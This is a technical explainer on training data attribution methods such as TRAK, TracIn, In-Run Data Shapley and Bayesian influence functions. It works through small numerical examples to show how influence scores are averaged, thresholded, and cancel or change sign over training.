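Part of the benefit may come from averaging over random projections rather than over training time. TRAK draws a new random projection matrix for every checkpoint, so averaging 20 checkpoints also averages 20 projections. Tong and colleagues show that averaging scores over $M$ independent models and projections shrinks the apparent influence of unrelated examples by a factor of $\sqrt M$. Projecting one checkpoint 20 times might give some of the same gain, but the experiment doesn't test this.

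Suppose the noise in a score has a part that all checkpoints of a run share, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, and a part that is independent between checkpoints, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{ckpt}}$. With $M$ runs and $T$ checkpoints from each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ckpt}}}{MT}.$$

If the variance between runs is 1 and the variance between checkpoints within a run is 4, the average over a hundred separately trained models has a variance of 0.05. With five runs of 20 checkpoints each, the variance is 0.24. With one run of 100 checkpoints, it is 1.04, and saving more checkpoints from that run can't bring it below 1.

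The single-run case matters most for large models, but Park and colleagues' smallest test used five runs. One can extrapolate to a single run by putting these two kinds of noise into the LDS formula, fitting it separately to the results for 5, 6 and 10 runs, and then setting $M=1$ and $T=100$. This gives an LDS between 0.26 and 0.31. The estimate is a guess because it assumes all 100 checkpoints would be equally good, but the last 100 checkpoints of one run would reach much further back in training than the last 20.

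Checkpoints from a single run also share one training set, so the remedy for duplicates no longer works. If both copies of an image are in the data, both are in the training set for every checkpoint. Close agreement among the checkpoints is also weak evidence because they share a seed, so scores that barely vary across 20 checkpoints could still be very different in a second run.

These were the last checkpoints of each run, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether an example's contribution changed earlier in training. Neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training tend to give similar results. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows this for a different score, which measures contributions relative to the final parameters of the language model Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the final checkpoint, from step 143,000, with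 one from step 140,000 as the reference left the rankings almost unchanged (mean Spearman correlation 0.997). Much earlier reference checkpoints gave markedly different rankings.

Using TRAK with early checkpoints would be a different experiment. Early checkpoints give less accurate scores on their own, so including them could lower the LDS even if they contained real information about training. Park and colleagues list it as an open question when checkpoints from one run can replace a full ensemble.

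### Equal weights and no time order

The TRAK formula gives every checkpoint the same weight, regardless of when in training it was saved, and doesn't use the learning rate. The order of the checkpoints doesn't matter either. For example, if two checkpoints have residuals of 0.9 and then 0.1, TRAK's score is zero whether the kernel term goes from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1. Averaging the per-checkpoint scores would instead give +0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second.

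The official software works the same way. The usage example in the TRAK README loops over a list of checkpoints, gives each an ID number, and computes the final scores once at the end. The ID doesn't record whether two checkpoints come from the same run, so the user has to know what the average covers. In TRAK's *Quickstart* tutorial, the list contains three small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

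For each checkpoint on the list, the TRAK code adds the kernel terms to one running total and the residual terms to another. It then divides both totals by the number of checkpoints used and multiplies the results. The saved scores are these products, so the output doesn't include each checkpoint's own scores. The final step accepts a list of checkpoint IDs, so a user can get one checkpoint's scores by listing only its ID.

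The TRAK code departs from the paper's equal weighting in one way. After inverting $\Phi^\top\Phi$, it divides the inverse by the mean absolute value of its entries to avoid numerical problems in 16-bit arithmetic. In the worked example with training examples A, B and C, that mean was 0.25, so kernel terms of 1, 0 and −1 become 4, 0 and −4. This doesn't change any ranking if there is only one checkpoint.

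With several checkpoints, the software's rescaling can give some more weight than others. Suppose a second checkpoint has the same gradients as the first, but twice as large. The paper's formula still gives 1, 0 and −1, because the inverse matrix shrinks fourfold while the products of gradients grow fourfold. The software rescales the inverse, which removes that shrinkage, so the kernel terms become 16, 0 and −16 and the second checkpoint counts four times as much as the first. This probably matters little for models trained in the same way, since their gradients should be of similar size, but it's worth checking when the checkpoints come from very different stages of training.

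### Soft-thresholding

After averaging, the published method applies *soft-thresholding*. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount $c$, and any score smaller than $c$ in absolute size becomes exactly zero:

$$S(\tau;c)=\operatorname{sign}(\tau)\,\max(|\tau|-c,\;0).$$

With $c=0.1$, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.15, −0.3 becomes −0.2, and 0.06 becomes 0. Park and colleagues choose $c$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the highest LDS on the models already trained for attribution.

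The justification for thresholding is that most training examples hardly affect any given query, so most small scores are noise. Each has little effect alone, but the LDS adds up thousands of them. If the scores of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images have noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sum of this noise over random halves of the data has a standard deviation of $0.5\times\sqrt{50{,}000}\times0.01\approx1.1$, which is enough to hide an image whose true score is 0.5. Tong and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory that a suitable threshold removes unrelated examples and keeps strongly influential ones, although it doesn't preserve exact sizes or rankings.

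Thresholding removes further information about disagreement between models. Suppose the kernel terms from three models are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04 for one example, and 1.8, −0.2 and −1.48 for another. Both sets average 0.04. If the residual is 0.5 everywhere, both combined scores are 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 turns both into zero. A zero in the output may therefore mean that the example hardly matters in any model, or that it matters a great deal in several models but in opposite directions. The TRAK software omits thresholding, so its users see 0.02 for both examples, but they still can't tell the two cases apart from that score.

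### Cheaper ensembles

In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to get the accuracy of an ensemble without training as many models. One method uses *dropout*, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step and is normally disabled after training. They leave it on while computing attribution scores, so each random choice of units gives a slightly different network with the same trained parameters. They treat these networks as the members of a TRAK ensemble.

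At a dropout rate of 0.1, TRAK scored higher on the LDS when it used several dropout variants of each of five trained models than when it used 25 ordinary models. This held for small classifiers trained on 5,000 images from either a handwritten digit dataset or CIFAR-2. For a Music Transformer, which generates piano music, variants of one trained model scored higher than ten separate models. Dropout variants similarly improved ordinary influence functions on the digits.

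A second version of the method uses the fact that TRAK averages the residual and kernel terms separately. The residual term needs only a prediction, but the kernel term needs a gradient for every training example, which takes far more computation. So Deng, Zhang and colleagues tried using dropout only for the residual term. The LDS was about as good, and scoring took around half the time. This suggests that much of the gain comes from better residuals. Dropout may improve them by making the network less confident. A thoroughly learned example then has a residual well above zero, and differences between such examples become easier to measure.

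The other method uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a trained network and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained a base Music Transformer for ten epochs, or full passes through the data. They then trained several adapters for ten more epochs, each on a different random half of the data. One base model with three adapters matched the LDS of five separate models, with 78% less training time, 61% less scoring time and 80% fewer parameters to store.

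| Members of the ensemble | Seed | Training data | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Different | Different random subsets | End |
| Last checkpoints of one run | Same | Same | Near the end |
| Dropout variants of one model | Same | Same | End |
| LoRA adapters on one base | Same base | Same for the base, then random halves | End |

Dropout works this well even though its variants share a seed, a dataset and a point in training, and so can't average out the randomness of a particular run. They must be removing some other kind of noise, which may again come from the projection if each variant gets a new one. In these small tests, that noise seems to matter more than the differences between runs. None of the lower-compute ensembles recovers information from early in training. Even the LoRA adapters share their base model's ten epochs of training.

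*dattri*, the attribution library by Deng and colleagues, includes a function that switches dropout back on for this purpose. Many recent language models train without dropout, and the method has not been shown to work for them.

### Ensembles on language models

For language models, researchers often use a very small ensemble or none. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) keeps the original design at a large scale. It trains three models of each size, each on a different random subset, and computes scores for 80 million training examples. *Daunce* (2025), which proposes a competing method, computes every LDS from a single model and says that it omits TRAK's ensemble.

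*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) also defines TRAK as a score from one model. Its formula uses gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the margin. The formula has no separate residual term, but a loss gradient already contains the residual as a factor. The residuals therefore also enter the matrix that the formula inverts, so the scores differ from those in the original paper. Li and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2-small from scratch on the WikiText-103 dataset. TRAK reached an LDS of 0.127, compared with 0.063 for TracIn and 0.151 for EK-FAC, an influence-function method with a more detailed approximation of the Hessian.

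Comparisons that run TRAK on a single checkpoint don't show how the full method would perform. On CIFAR-2, the ensemble raised the LDS about fivefold. Limiting every method to one model favors those that are less noisy to begin with. That may still be the fair comparison in practice, because few people can afford to train a large language model ten times.

Other recent evaluations leave TRAK out. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives no TRAK score for its language-model test, citing the lack of a known public implementation for large language models. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, uses 400 retrained models to compare four methods other than TRAK on a fine-tuned GPT-2. None of these language-model studies tests whether several checkpoints of one run can replace separate models.

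*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) comes closest to comparing checkpoints, although it doesn't combine them. It computed TRAK scores for the WikiText-2 training data twice, once from GPT-2 before fine-tuning and once from the fine-tuned model. It then ran a new round of fine-tuning on the top 60% of the data by each set of scores. Both selections beat a random one and did about equally well, so the earlier checkpoint was good enough for choosing data. But keeping 60% is a coarse use of the scores, because an example near the top of the list could lose most of its score between the two checkpoints and still be selected.

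## How sums along a training run work and how they cancel

TracIn follows a single model through training and adds up how much each example lowered or raised the query's loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) models the method on the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the total change in a function equals the sum of its small changes along a path. Here the function is the query's loss, and the path is the sequence of parameters during training.

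### From one gradient step to a score

Suppose first that training uses one example per step. At step $t$ the parameters are $\theta_t$, the example is $z$, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is $\eta_t$. Gradient descent moves the parameters to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the move:

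$$L(q;\theta_{t+1}) \approx L(q;\theta_t) + \nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives the drop in the query's loss:

$$L(q;\theta_t)-L(q;\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

This drop is the *step contribution* of $z$. It is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because a step that lowers the loss on $z$ then lowers it on the query too. The TracIn score adds up the step contributions over every step that used $z$:

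$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. They had lowered the learning rate for these experiments, which makes a first-order estimate more accurate. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before each step, so they need a different formula.

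### What the scores add up to

The idealised TracIn score uses the actual drop in the query's loss at each step in place of the estimate. For these scores, Pruthi and colleagues prove a lemma:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,q)=L(q;\theta_0)-L(q;\theta_T).$$

The scores of all training examples add up to the query's total loss reduction over the run. Each step uses exactly one example, so adding up the examples' scores adds up the drops in loss from all the steps. In that sum, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the intermediate losses cancel.

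The one-parameter model with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the training data are 2 and 7, the query is 6, the learning rate is 0.5, and training starts at $\theta=0$, where the query's loss is 18.

| Step | Example | $\theta$ afterwards | Query's loss afterwards | Actual drop | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
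| 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

The example 2 gets an idealised score of $5.5-2.5=3$, and the example 7 gets 14.5. Together they make 17.5, the fall in loss from 18 to 0.5. The first-order scores are 4 and 21, and their sum of 25 is far too large because the steps are big.

The example 2 helps at step 1, when it pulls the parameter up from 0 towards the query's value of 6. It hurts at step 3, when the parameter has reached 4 and the example pulls it back down. So an example's step contribution can change sign even in a model with one parameter and a convex loss, and researchers have seen sign changes in neural networks too.

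### Net and gross influence

Opposite contributions can offset each other completely. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a run uses an example four times, with these gradient dot products:

| Use | Dot product | Step contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | +3 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Write $c_t$ for the step contributions. The *net influence* is their sum and the *gross influence* is the sum of their absolute sizes:

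$$N=\sum_t c_t = 0,\qquad G=\sum_t |c_t| = 1.4.$$

An example whose gradient was perpendicular to the query's at every step would also have a net influence of 0, but its gross influence would be 0 too. TracIn gives only $N$, so both examples get the same score. Someone who computed the score halfway through training would have found 0.7 for the first example and ranked it as helpful.

Gross influence doesn't satisfy the lemma, so gross scores don't sum to the query's loss reduction. It also depends on how finely we divide the run. If we combine the second and third uses into one interval, their contributions cancel within it and $G$ falls from 1.4 to 0.8, while $N$ stays at 0. Noise also inflates gross influence. An example that contributes 0.01 with a random sign at each of 100 uses has a gross influence of 1, but its net influence will typically be about 0.1 in either direction.

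### Dividing a batch's effect

Real training runs use batches, for which the idealised score is not clearly defined. The whole batch causes a single drop in loss, and Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide it among the examples. The first-order score can be divided because the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. In a batch of $b$ examples, each example's score is the learning rate times its dot product, divided by $b$.

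*Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which divides the actual drop in the query's loss using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. At each step, the payoff for any part of the batch is how much the query's loss would have dropped if only that part had updated the model. An example's share is the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the batch's examples could join. Suppose that example A alone would lower the loss by 5, example B alone by 7, and both together by 10. A adds 5 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its share is 4. B adds 7 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its share is 6, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 10.

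In-Run Data Shapley then adds up each example's shares over every step of the run. The total over all examples equals the query's loss reduction, which extends the TracIn lemma to batches. To first order, a share is the learning rate times the gradient dot product, so the first-order version is the same as TracIn computed at every step. A second-order version corrects for overlap within the batch, so near-copies of an example in the same batch each get less credit. In tests on GPT-2 at two learning rates, the first-order estimate of a step's effect was typically within 10% of the true value and the second-order estimate within 4%.

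The method computes its scores while the model trains, so the query must be available before training starts. The first-order version takes hardly longer than ordinary training. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but the GPT-2 experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the scores in those experiments only approximately divide the actual loss reduction among the training examples.

These scores are sums over steps, so contributions from different steps can cancel, as they can in TracIn. About 16% of the text in a subset of the Pile, a large collection of training text, had a negative second-order total. GPT-2 retrained without that text reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that net scores can still identify text that slows training. But we can learn little from it about text with scores near zero, where an example with large offsetting contributions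 looks like an irrelevant one.

### From every step to a few checkpoints

Most people choose their queries after training, when the intermediate parameters are gone except for a few saved checkpoints. For this case Pruthi and colleagues propose TracInCP. With $k$ checkpoints saved at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$, the score is

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(q;\theta_{t_i}).$$

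The derivation assumes that, between neighbouring checkpoints, training uses each example exactly once and keeps the learning rate constant. The formula then replaces the parameters the model had when it trained on an example with those of the next checkpoint.

This substitution changes what the score measures. Suppose the four uses in the table above are split between two identical copies of an example, with the first two uses going to the first copy and the last two to the second. Summing over every step at which each copy was used gives +0.7 for one and −0.7 for the other. TracInCP gives both copies the same score, which is 0 if there is a checkpoint at each of the four steps. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that step-by-step scores for identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude because training order is random. It describes TracInCP's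 equal scores as closer to the expected influence over many possible orders, but someone studying one particular run may care about the difference.

Pruthi and colleagues also suggest reading the formula as an approximation of the influence an example would have had if training had used it at each of the checkpoints. This reading is the natural one for large language models, which often see each example only once. The true TracIn sum for such an example has one term, so nothing in it can cancel. A TracInCP score over ten checkpoints still has ten terms, most of them for uses that never happened. If these terms cancel, that shows only that the example would have had opposite effects at different times if training had used it then.

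### How the choice of checkpoints shapes the total

FG-Trac shows how much depends on which checkpoints are selected. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes this system, which records when a training pipeline used each data sample and how the sample affected the model, with cryptographic protection against later changes to the records. To score the effects, it uses a form of TracInCP with three checkpoints, placed at large drops in the validation loss (the loss on data held out from training). This placement avoids the noisy beginning of training and the flat end. The system computes gradients for the last layer only and leaves out the learning rate.

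In the four-use example, suppose there is a checkpoint at each use and we keep three of them. Without the learning rate, the possible totals are:

| Checkpoints kept | Total |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | +4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | +3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | −3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −4 |

The example looks helpful in two cases and harmful in the other two, and no selection gives the full total of 0. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* also criticizes TracInCP in general because its results depend heavily on the checkpoints chosen.

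One reason to prefer checkpoints where the loss is falling is that loss gradients become tiny after training converges, so late checkpoints add little. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. Checkpoints with large loss reductions also did better than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

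However, this rule may favour helpful contributions over harmful ones. By the lemma, the step contributions of all examples add up to the change in the query's loss, so helpful contributions dominate when that loss is falling quickly and harmful ones dominate when it is rising. Selecting only the drops therefore tends to leave out periods when training raised the query's loss. FG-Trac also selects by the average validation loss, so its three checkpoints may miss the time when a particular query's loss changed most.

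Different checkpoints also single out different data. Pruthi and colleagues used TracInCP to look for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images by their *self-influence*, the score an example gets when it is also the query. The epoch-30 checkpoint flagged more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the epoch-150 checkpoint flagged more mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learns the classes at different times.

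Leaving out the learning rate can make contributions appear to cancel when they didn't. Suppose the learning rate in the four-use example falls from 0.1 to 0.01 after the second use, as it might in an ordinary training schedule. The step contributions are then 0.4, 0.3, −0.03 and −0.04, and the net influence is 0.63, but the sum of the dot products without the learning rate is still zero. Pruthi and colleagues found that weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well as using the learning rate, but that test also used self-influence. The dot product of an example's gradient with itself is never negative, so self-influence terms can't cancel. The result therefore doesn't show that the learning rate is unimportant for other queries.

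Even well-placed checkpoints only approximate the training steps around them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the warning that this may reduce accuracy. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* compared checkpoint estimates of a related score with exact values on the small language model Pythia-70M. The correlation was 0.62 in an early interval and 0.95 in a late one, so a checkpoint sum may be least accurate for early contributions.

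Some published results labeled TracIn don't sum over the training run. In their GPT-2 comparison, Li and colleagues computed the TracIn score from the final checkpoint alone. Their result is evidence about plain gradient dot products at the end of training, but not about how well a sum along the run would have done.

Cancellation over time is also easy to confuse with cancellation across queries or examples. In one FG-Trac audit, a participant in a brain-scan dataset had a positive influence on predictions for 22 other people and a negative influence on predictions for 36, giving a net score of about +7,487. The positive effects must have been larger on average, but the net score alone doesn't show that most of the effects were negative. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* cites earlier work suggesting that a network's last layer can produce large scores of opposite sign for different examples.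 This is a reason for caution with any method that uses only the last layer, but it concerns cancellation between examples, not changes in one example's effect over time.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"The influence of this example at step 3" can mean at least three things. In each definition below, a positive value means that the example helped the query.

- The *step contribution* is the drop in the query's loss that the example causes at one training step.
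- The *cumulative effect* at a given time is the query's loss after training without the example up to that time, minus its loss after training with it.
- The *timed removal effect* is the rise in the final model's loss on the query when we remove the example from one step only and leave all the other steps as they were.

The run with the numbers 2 and 7 is small enough to compute all three exactly. These are the values for the example 2, which training used at steps 1 and 3. The cumulative effect comes from a second run that skips both steps.

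| Step | Step contribution | Running total | Cumulative effect | Timed removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.5 | 5.5 | +5.5 | +0.13 |
| 2 | not used | 5.5 | +1.13 | not used |
| 3 | −2.5 | 3.0 | −1.38 | −0.38 |
| 4 | not used | 3.0 | −0.22 | not used |

The idealised TracIn score of the example 2 is +3, but training without it would have given a slightly better final model, with the parameter at 5.25 instead of 5 and so closer to the query's value of 6. The example lowered the query's loss by 5.5 at step 1, but most of that benefit was temporary, because the example 7 would soon have pulled the parameter up anyway. TracIn counts the full drop when it happens, whether or not it lasts.

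TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley estimate an example's contribution at each training step and add up the estimates. Leave-one-out retraining measures the example's cumulative effect at the end of training. The influence function and TRAK estimate this same final effect, with TRAK estimating the effect on the margin. Both give each example a single positive or negative number, so they can't show whether its effect changed sign during training.

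Measuring the cumulative effect throughout training takes more work. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) retrained a small network without one example and compared losses at each point in training. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one used here, so a negative value means the example helped. They also computed Bayesian influence at many checkpoints. It measures the response to extra weight on an example, so strictly speaking it is none of the three quantities, but in their small network its curve resembled the one from retraining.

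Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, estimate how much the cumulative effect changes between two chosen times, which is not the same as the sum of the step contributions in that window. In the table, the cumulative effect falls from +5.5 to +1.13 during step 2, so the window containing only that step has a value of about −4.4, even though training didn't use the example in that step. The value is negative because the earlier advantage shrank. A negative value for a window is therefore weak evidence that the example was pushing the model in the wrong direction at the time.

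Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the timed removal effect, which they call trajectory-specific leave-one-out. For an example used at step $s$, their approximation is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^\top\Bigl[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Bigr]\nabla L(z;\theta_s),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $k$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. There are two differences from a step contribution. The query's gradient comes from the final model, and the product in brackets carries the example's push through every later step. In the small run each later step halves the push, so the formula gives $0.5\times(-1)\times\tfrac18\times(-2)=0.125$ for step 1. The exact value is 0.13.

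All three quantities can change sign over a run, but not necessarily together. In the four-use example, the step contribution turns negative at the third use while the running total never falls below zero. In the small run, the cumulative effect turns negative even though the running total stays at 3 or more. The sum of an example's timed removal effects approximates its final cumulative effect (here −0.24, compared with −0.22), but the sum of its step contributions is not guaranteed to do so.

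Experiments that remove data for a short time need the same care. Lee and colleagues removed one example for 100 epochs of training at a time and found the largest effect when that window coincided with the peak in Bayesian influence. But they measured the query's loss during those 100 epochs, not in the final model. The experiment therefore confirms that the example mattered most to learning at that time, but doesn't show how much of the effect lasted until the end of training.

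### The cancellation objection

Lee and colleagues argue that a score summed over training may hide an example's effect at a particular stage. If the example's influence changes sign, contributions from different stages could offset each other in the total. They direct this objection at TracIn and at *unrolling* methods, which follow a small change through the later steps of training. An example that was essential early on and harmful afterwards could score zero, which would mislead someone who wants to know how a model acquired an ability.

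They also acknowledge that such a total may still be right about the overall effect. If someone is deciding whether to delete an example before the next training run, it doesn't matter much how the example's effect changed during the last one.

This reply is stronger for unrolling methods than for TracIn. An unrolling method in effect adds up the effects of removing the example at different times in training, each measured on the final model. If these sum to zero, removing the example should leave the final output about the same. TracIn's total is correct only as a division of the loss reduction that occurred during this run. It can have the opposite sign from the effect of removing the example, as in the example with the numbers 2 and 7. So a TracIn score of zero may hide an early contribution and also misrepresent the overall effect.

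Lee and colleagues raise the possibility of cancellation but do not measure it. No published study appears to compare net with gross influence for individual examples over a training run, so nobody knows how often large contributions cancel in practice. Any run that computes In-Run Data Shapley already produces the numbers needed for this comparison, since it calculates each step's contribution before adding it to the total.

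Xu and Wu come closest to measuring cancellation. They removed each of 256 randomly chosen training examples for one epoch at a time, retrained the model for that epoch and recorded the change in loss. Comparing the sum of these changes with the sum of their absolute values would give a rough measure of cancellation. Instead, they standardised the values within each epoch to look for patterns, which sets each epoch's average to zero and hides which effects were helpful. They also compared rankings from early and late training and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) from 0.15 to 0.78. A low correlation shows that different examples mattered at different times, but this can happen without any example's effect changing sign.

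Another experiment recorded the signs of the contributions, but only for whole updates. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) trained a small network to copy another network's outputs that were not directly related to recognising digits, and the copy learned to recognise digits anyway. The training gradient pointed in a direction that also improved digit recognition on about 78% of steps, and the other way on the rest. If all steps had contributed equally in size, the net effect would have been $0.78-0.22=0.56$ of the gross effect. The true ratio could be quite different because the alignment was stronger early in training, and a single example's contributions could cancel much more or much less than those of a whole batch.

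### Averaging over models and summing over time

Positive and negative terms can cancel in TRAK's averages, as they can in TracIn's sums. If an example has kernel terms of +4, +3, −3 and −4 in four models, with equal residuals, both the mean kernel term and the TRAK score are zero.

If the four models come from different seeds, the disagreement is probably noise. Zero is a reasonable estimate of the example's typical effect, and training more models would make the estimate more precise. If they are four checkpoints of one run, in that order, the example's gradient agreed with the query's early on and opposed it later. More checkpoints would show this pattern in more detail. TRAK's average removes both seed noise and real change over time, so you can't tell from a score of zero which of them it removed.

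Park and colleagues' experiments had little exposure to this problem because they used only checkpoints from late in training. The risk arises when someone adds early checkpoints to a TRAK ensemble to try to capture the whole run.

TracIn has the opposite weakness. It covers the whole run, but from one run alone we can't tell whether a pattern in its step contributions would recur with another seed. One can compute TracIn on several runs and average the totals. With $M$ runs, and $c_{m,t}$ for the contribution at stage $t$ of run $m$, the result is

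$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_t c_{m,t}=\sum_t\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m c_{m,t}\Bigr).$$

Both sides give the same final score, with less seed noise than a score from a single run. But the right-hand side first produces an average for each stage, and these averages show whether the example helped early and hurt late, a change that is hidden once they are added up.

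## Evidence that influence changes sign during training

Stage-by-stage averages are only worth keeping if an example's effect changes during training. Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it can. They tracked influence through the training of a small linear network and of language models. They didn't compute TRAK scores, so their results don't show how much such changes affect TRAK in practice.

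### Measuring influence before training has finished

The ordinary influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which an early checkpoint hasn't. Lee and colleagues used the Bayesian influence function instead, in the form that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* developed for single checkpoints. It considers many parameter settings near the checkpoint $\theta_t$ and gives each one a probability:

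$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k L(z_k;\theta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Settings with a low total training loss are more probable, and so are settings close to the checkpoint. The constant $\gamma$ controls how closely the settings cluster around the checkpoint.

Now give training example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\beta$ in the total loss. Settings that fit $z_i$ well become more probable, which changes the query's average loss. Differentiating gives

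$$\text{BIF}(z_i,q)=\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[L(q;\theta)]=-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(L(z_i;\theta),\,L(q;\theta)\bigr).$$

If the settings that fit $z_i$ well also tend to fit the query well, the covariance is positive, and giving $z_i$ more weight lowers the query's average loss. A helpful example therefore has a negative Bayesian influence.

In the one-parameter model with the training numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the total loss has a curvature of 4, so without the $\gamma$ term, $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/4. The loss on the example 6 has a slope of −3 at the mean, and its covariance with $\theta$ is the slope times the variance, or −0.75. The Bayesian influence of that example on $\theta$ is therefore +0.75, so deleting it should lower $\theta$ by 0.75, the same change the ordinary influence function predicted. For larger models with a single well-behaved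 minimum, the ordinary influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

The definition does not require $\theta_t$ to be a minimum. If $\gamma=4$ and the same model has only reached $\theta=1$, the distribution centres on 2, halfway between the checkpoint and the minimum, and the influence is +0.5. Unless $\gamma$ is large, the calculation partly describes parameters that training has not yet reached.

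In a neural network, the covariance has to be estimated by sampling. Lee and colleagues used a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly takes a small gradient step with random noise added. After each step, they recorded the loss on every example of interest. They then estimated the covariance for any two examples from their recorded losses, without computing a Hessian.

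Lee and colleagues argue that the derivative exists even at a checkpoint taken before the optimiser has seen $z_i$. It then measures how the query's loss would respond if $z_i$ were added to the training loss with a small weight. Once $z_i$ is in use, the derivative measures the response to increasing its weight.

### Why a transition could reverse the sign

Lee and colleagues predict sign changes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models whose loss can be flat in some directions at its minima. In this theory, different regions of parameter space, or *phases*, compete. With $n$ training examples, the most probable phase is roughly the one with the smallest value of

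$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss at the best point in the phase. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity, and it is small if many nearby parameter settings fit almost as well as the best one.

Suppose a simple phase has a loss of 0.5 and $\lambda=5$, while a complex phase has a loss of 0.4 and $\lambda=15$. With 500 examples the values are 281 and 293, so the simple phase is more probable. With 800 examples they are 433 and 420, so the complex phase is. Because the probability ratio is the exponential of the difference, the more probable phase is over 100,000 times as probable as the other at both points. Both phases have substantial probability only in a narrow range around 650 examples.

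The law of total covariance shows what happens to influence in that range. Let $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ be the probabilities of the old and new phases, and let $\mu$ stand for an example's average loss within a phase. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L_i,L_q)=\underbrace{\pi_U\operatorname{Cov}_U+\pi_V\operatorname{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{q,U}-\mu_{q,V})}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

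The between-phase part exists because switching phases changes both losses together. The product $\pi_U\pi_V$ reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the phases are equally likely.

Suppose the covariance is +0.2 within the old phase and −0.1 within the new one. The training example's average loss falls from 3 to 1 between the phases, and the query's falls from 2 to 1.

| Probability of new phase | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Total covariance |
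|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | −0.025 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The example helps at first, helps most midway through the transition, and is harmful once the transition ends. A sign change can also be temporary. If the query's average loss instead rose from 1 to 2, the between-phase part would be −0.5 at the midpoint and the total would be −0.45, even though the example helps within the old phase.

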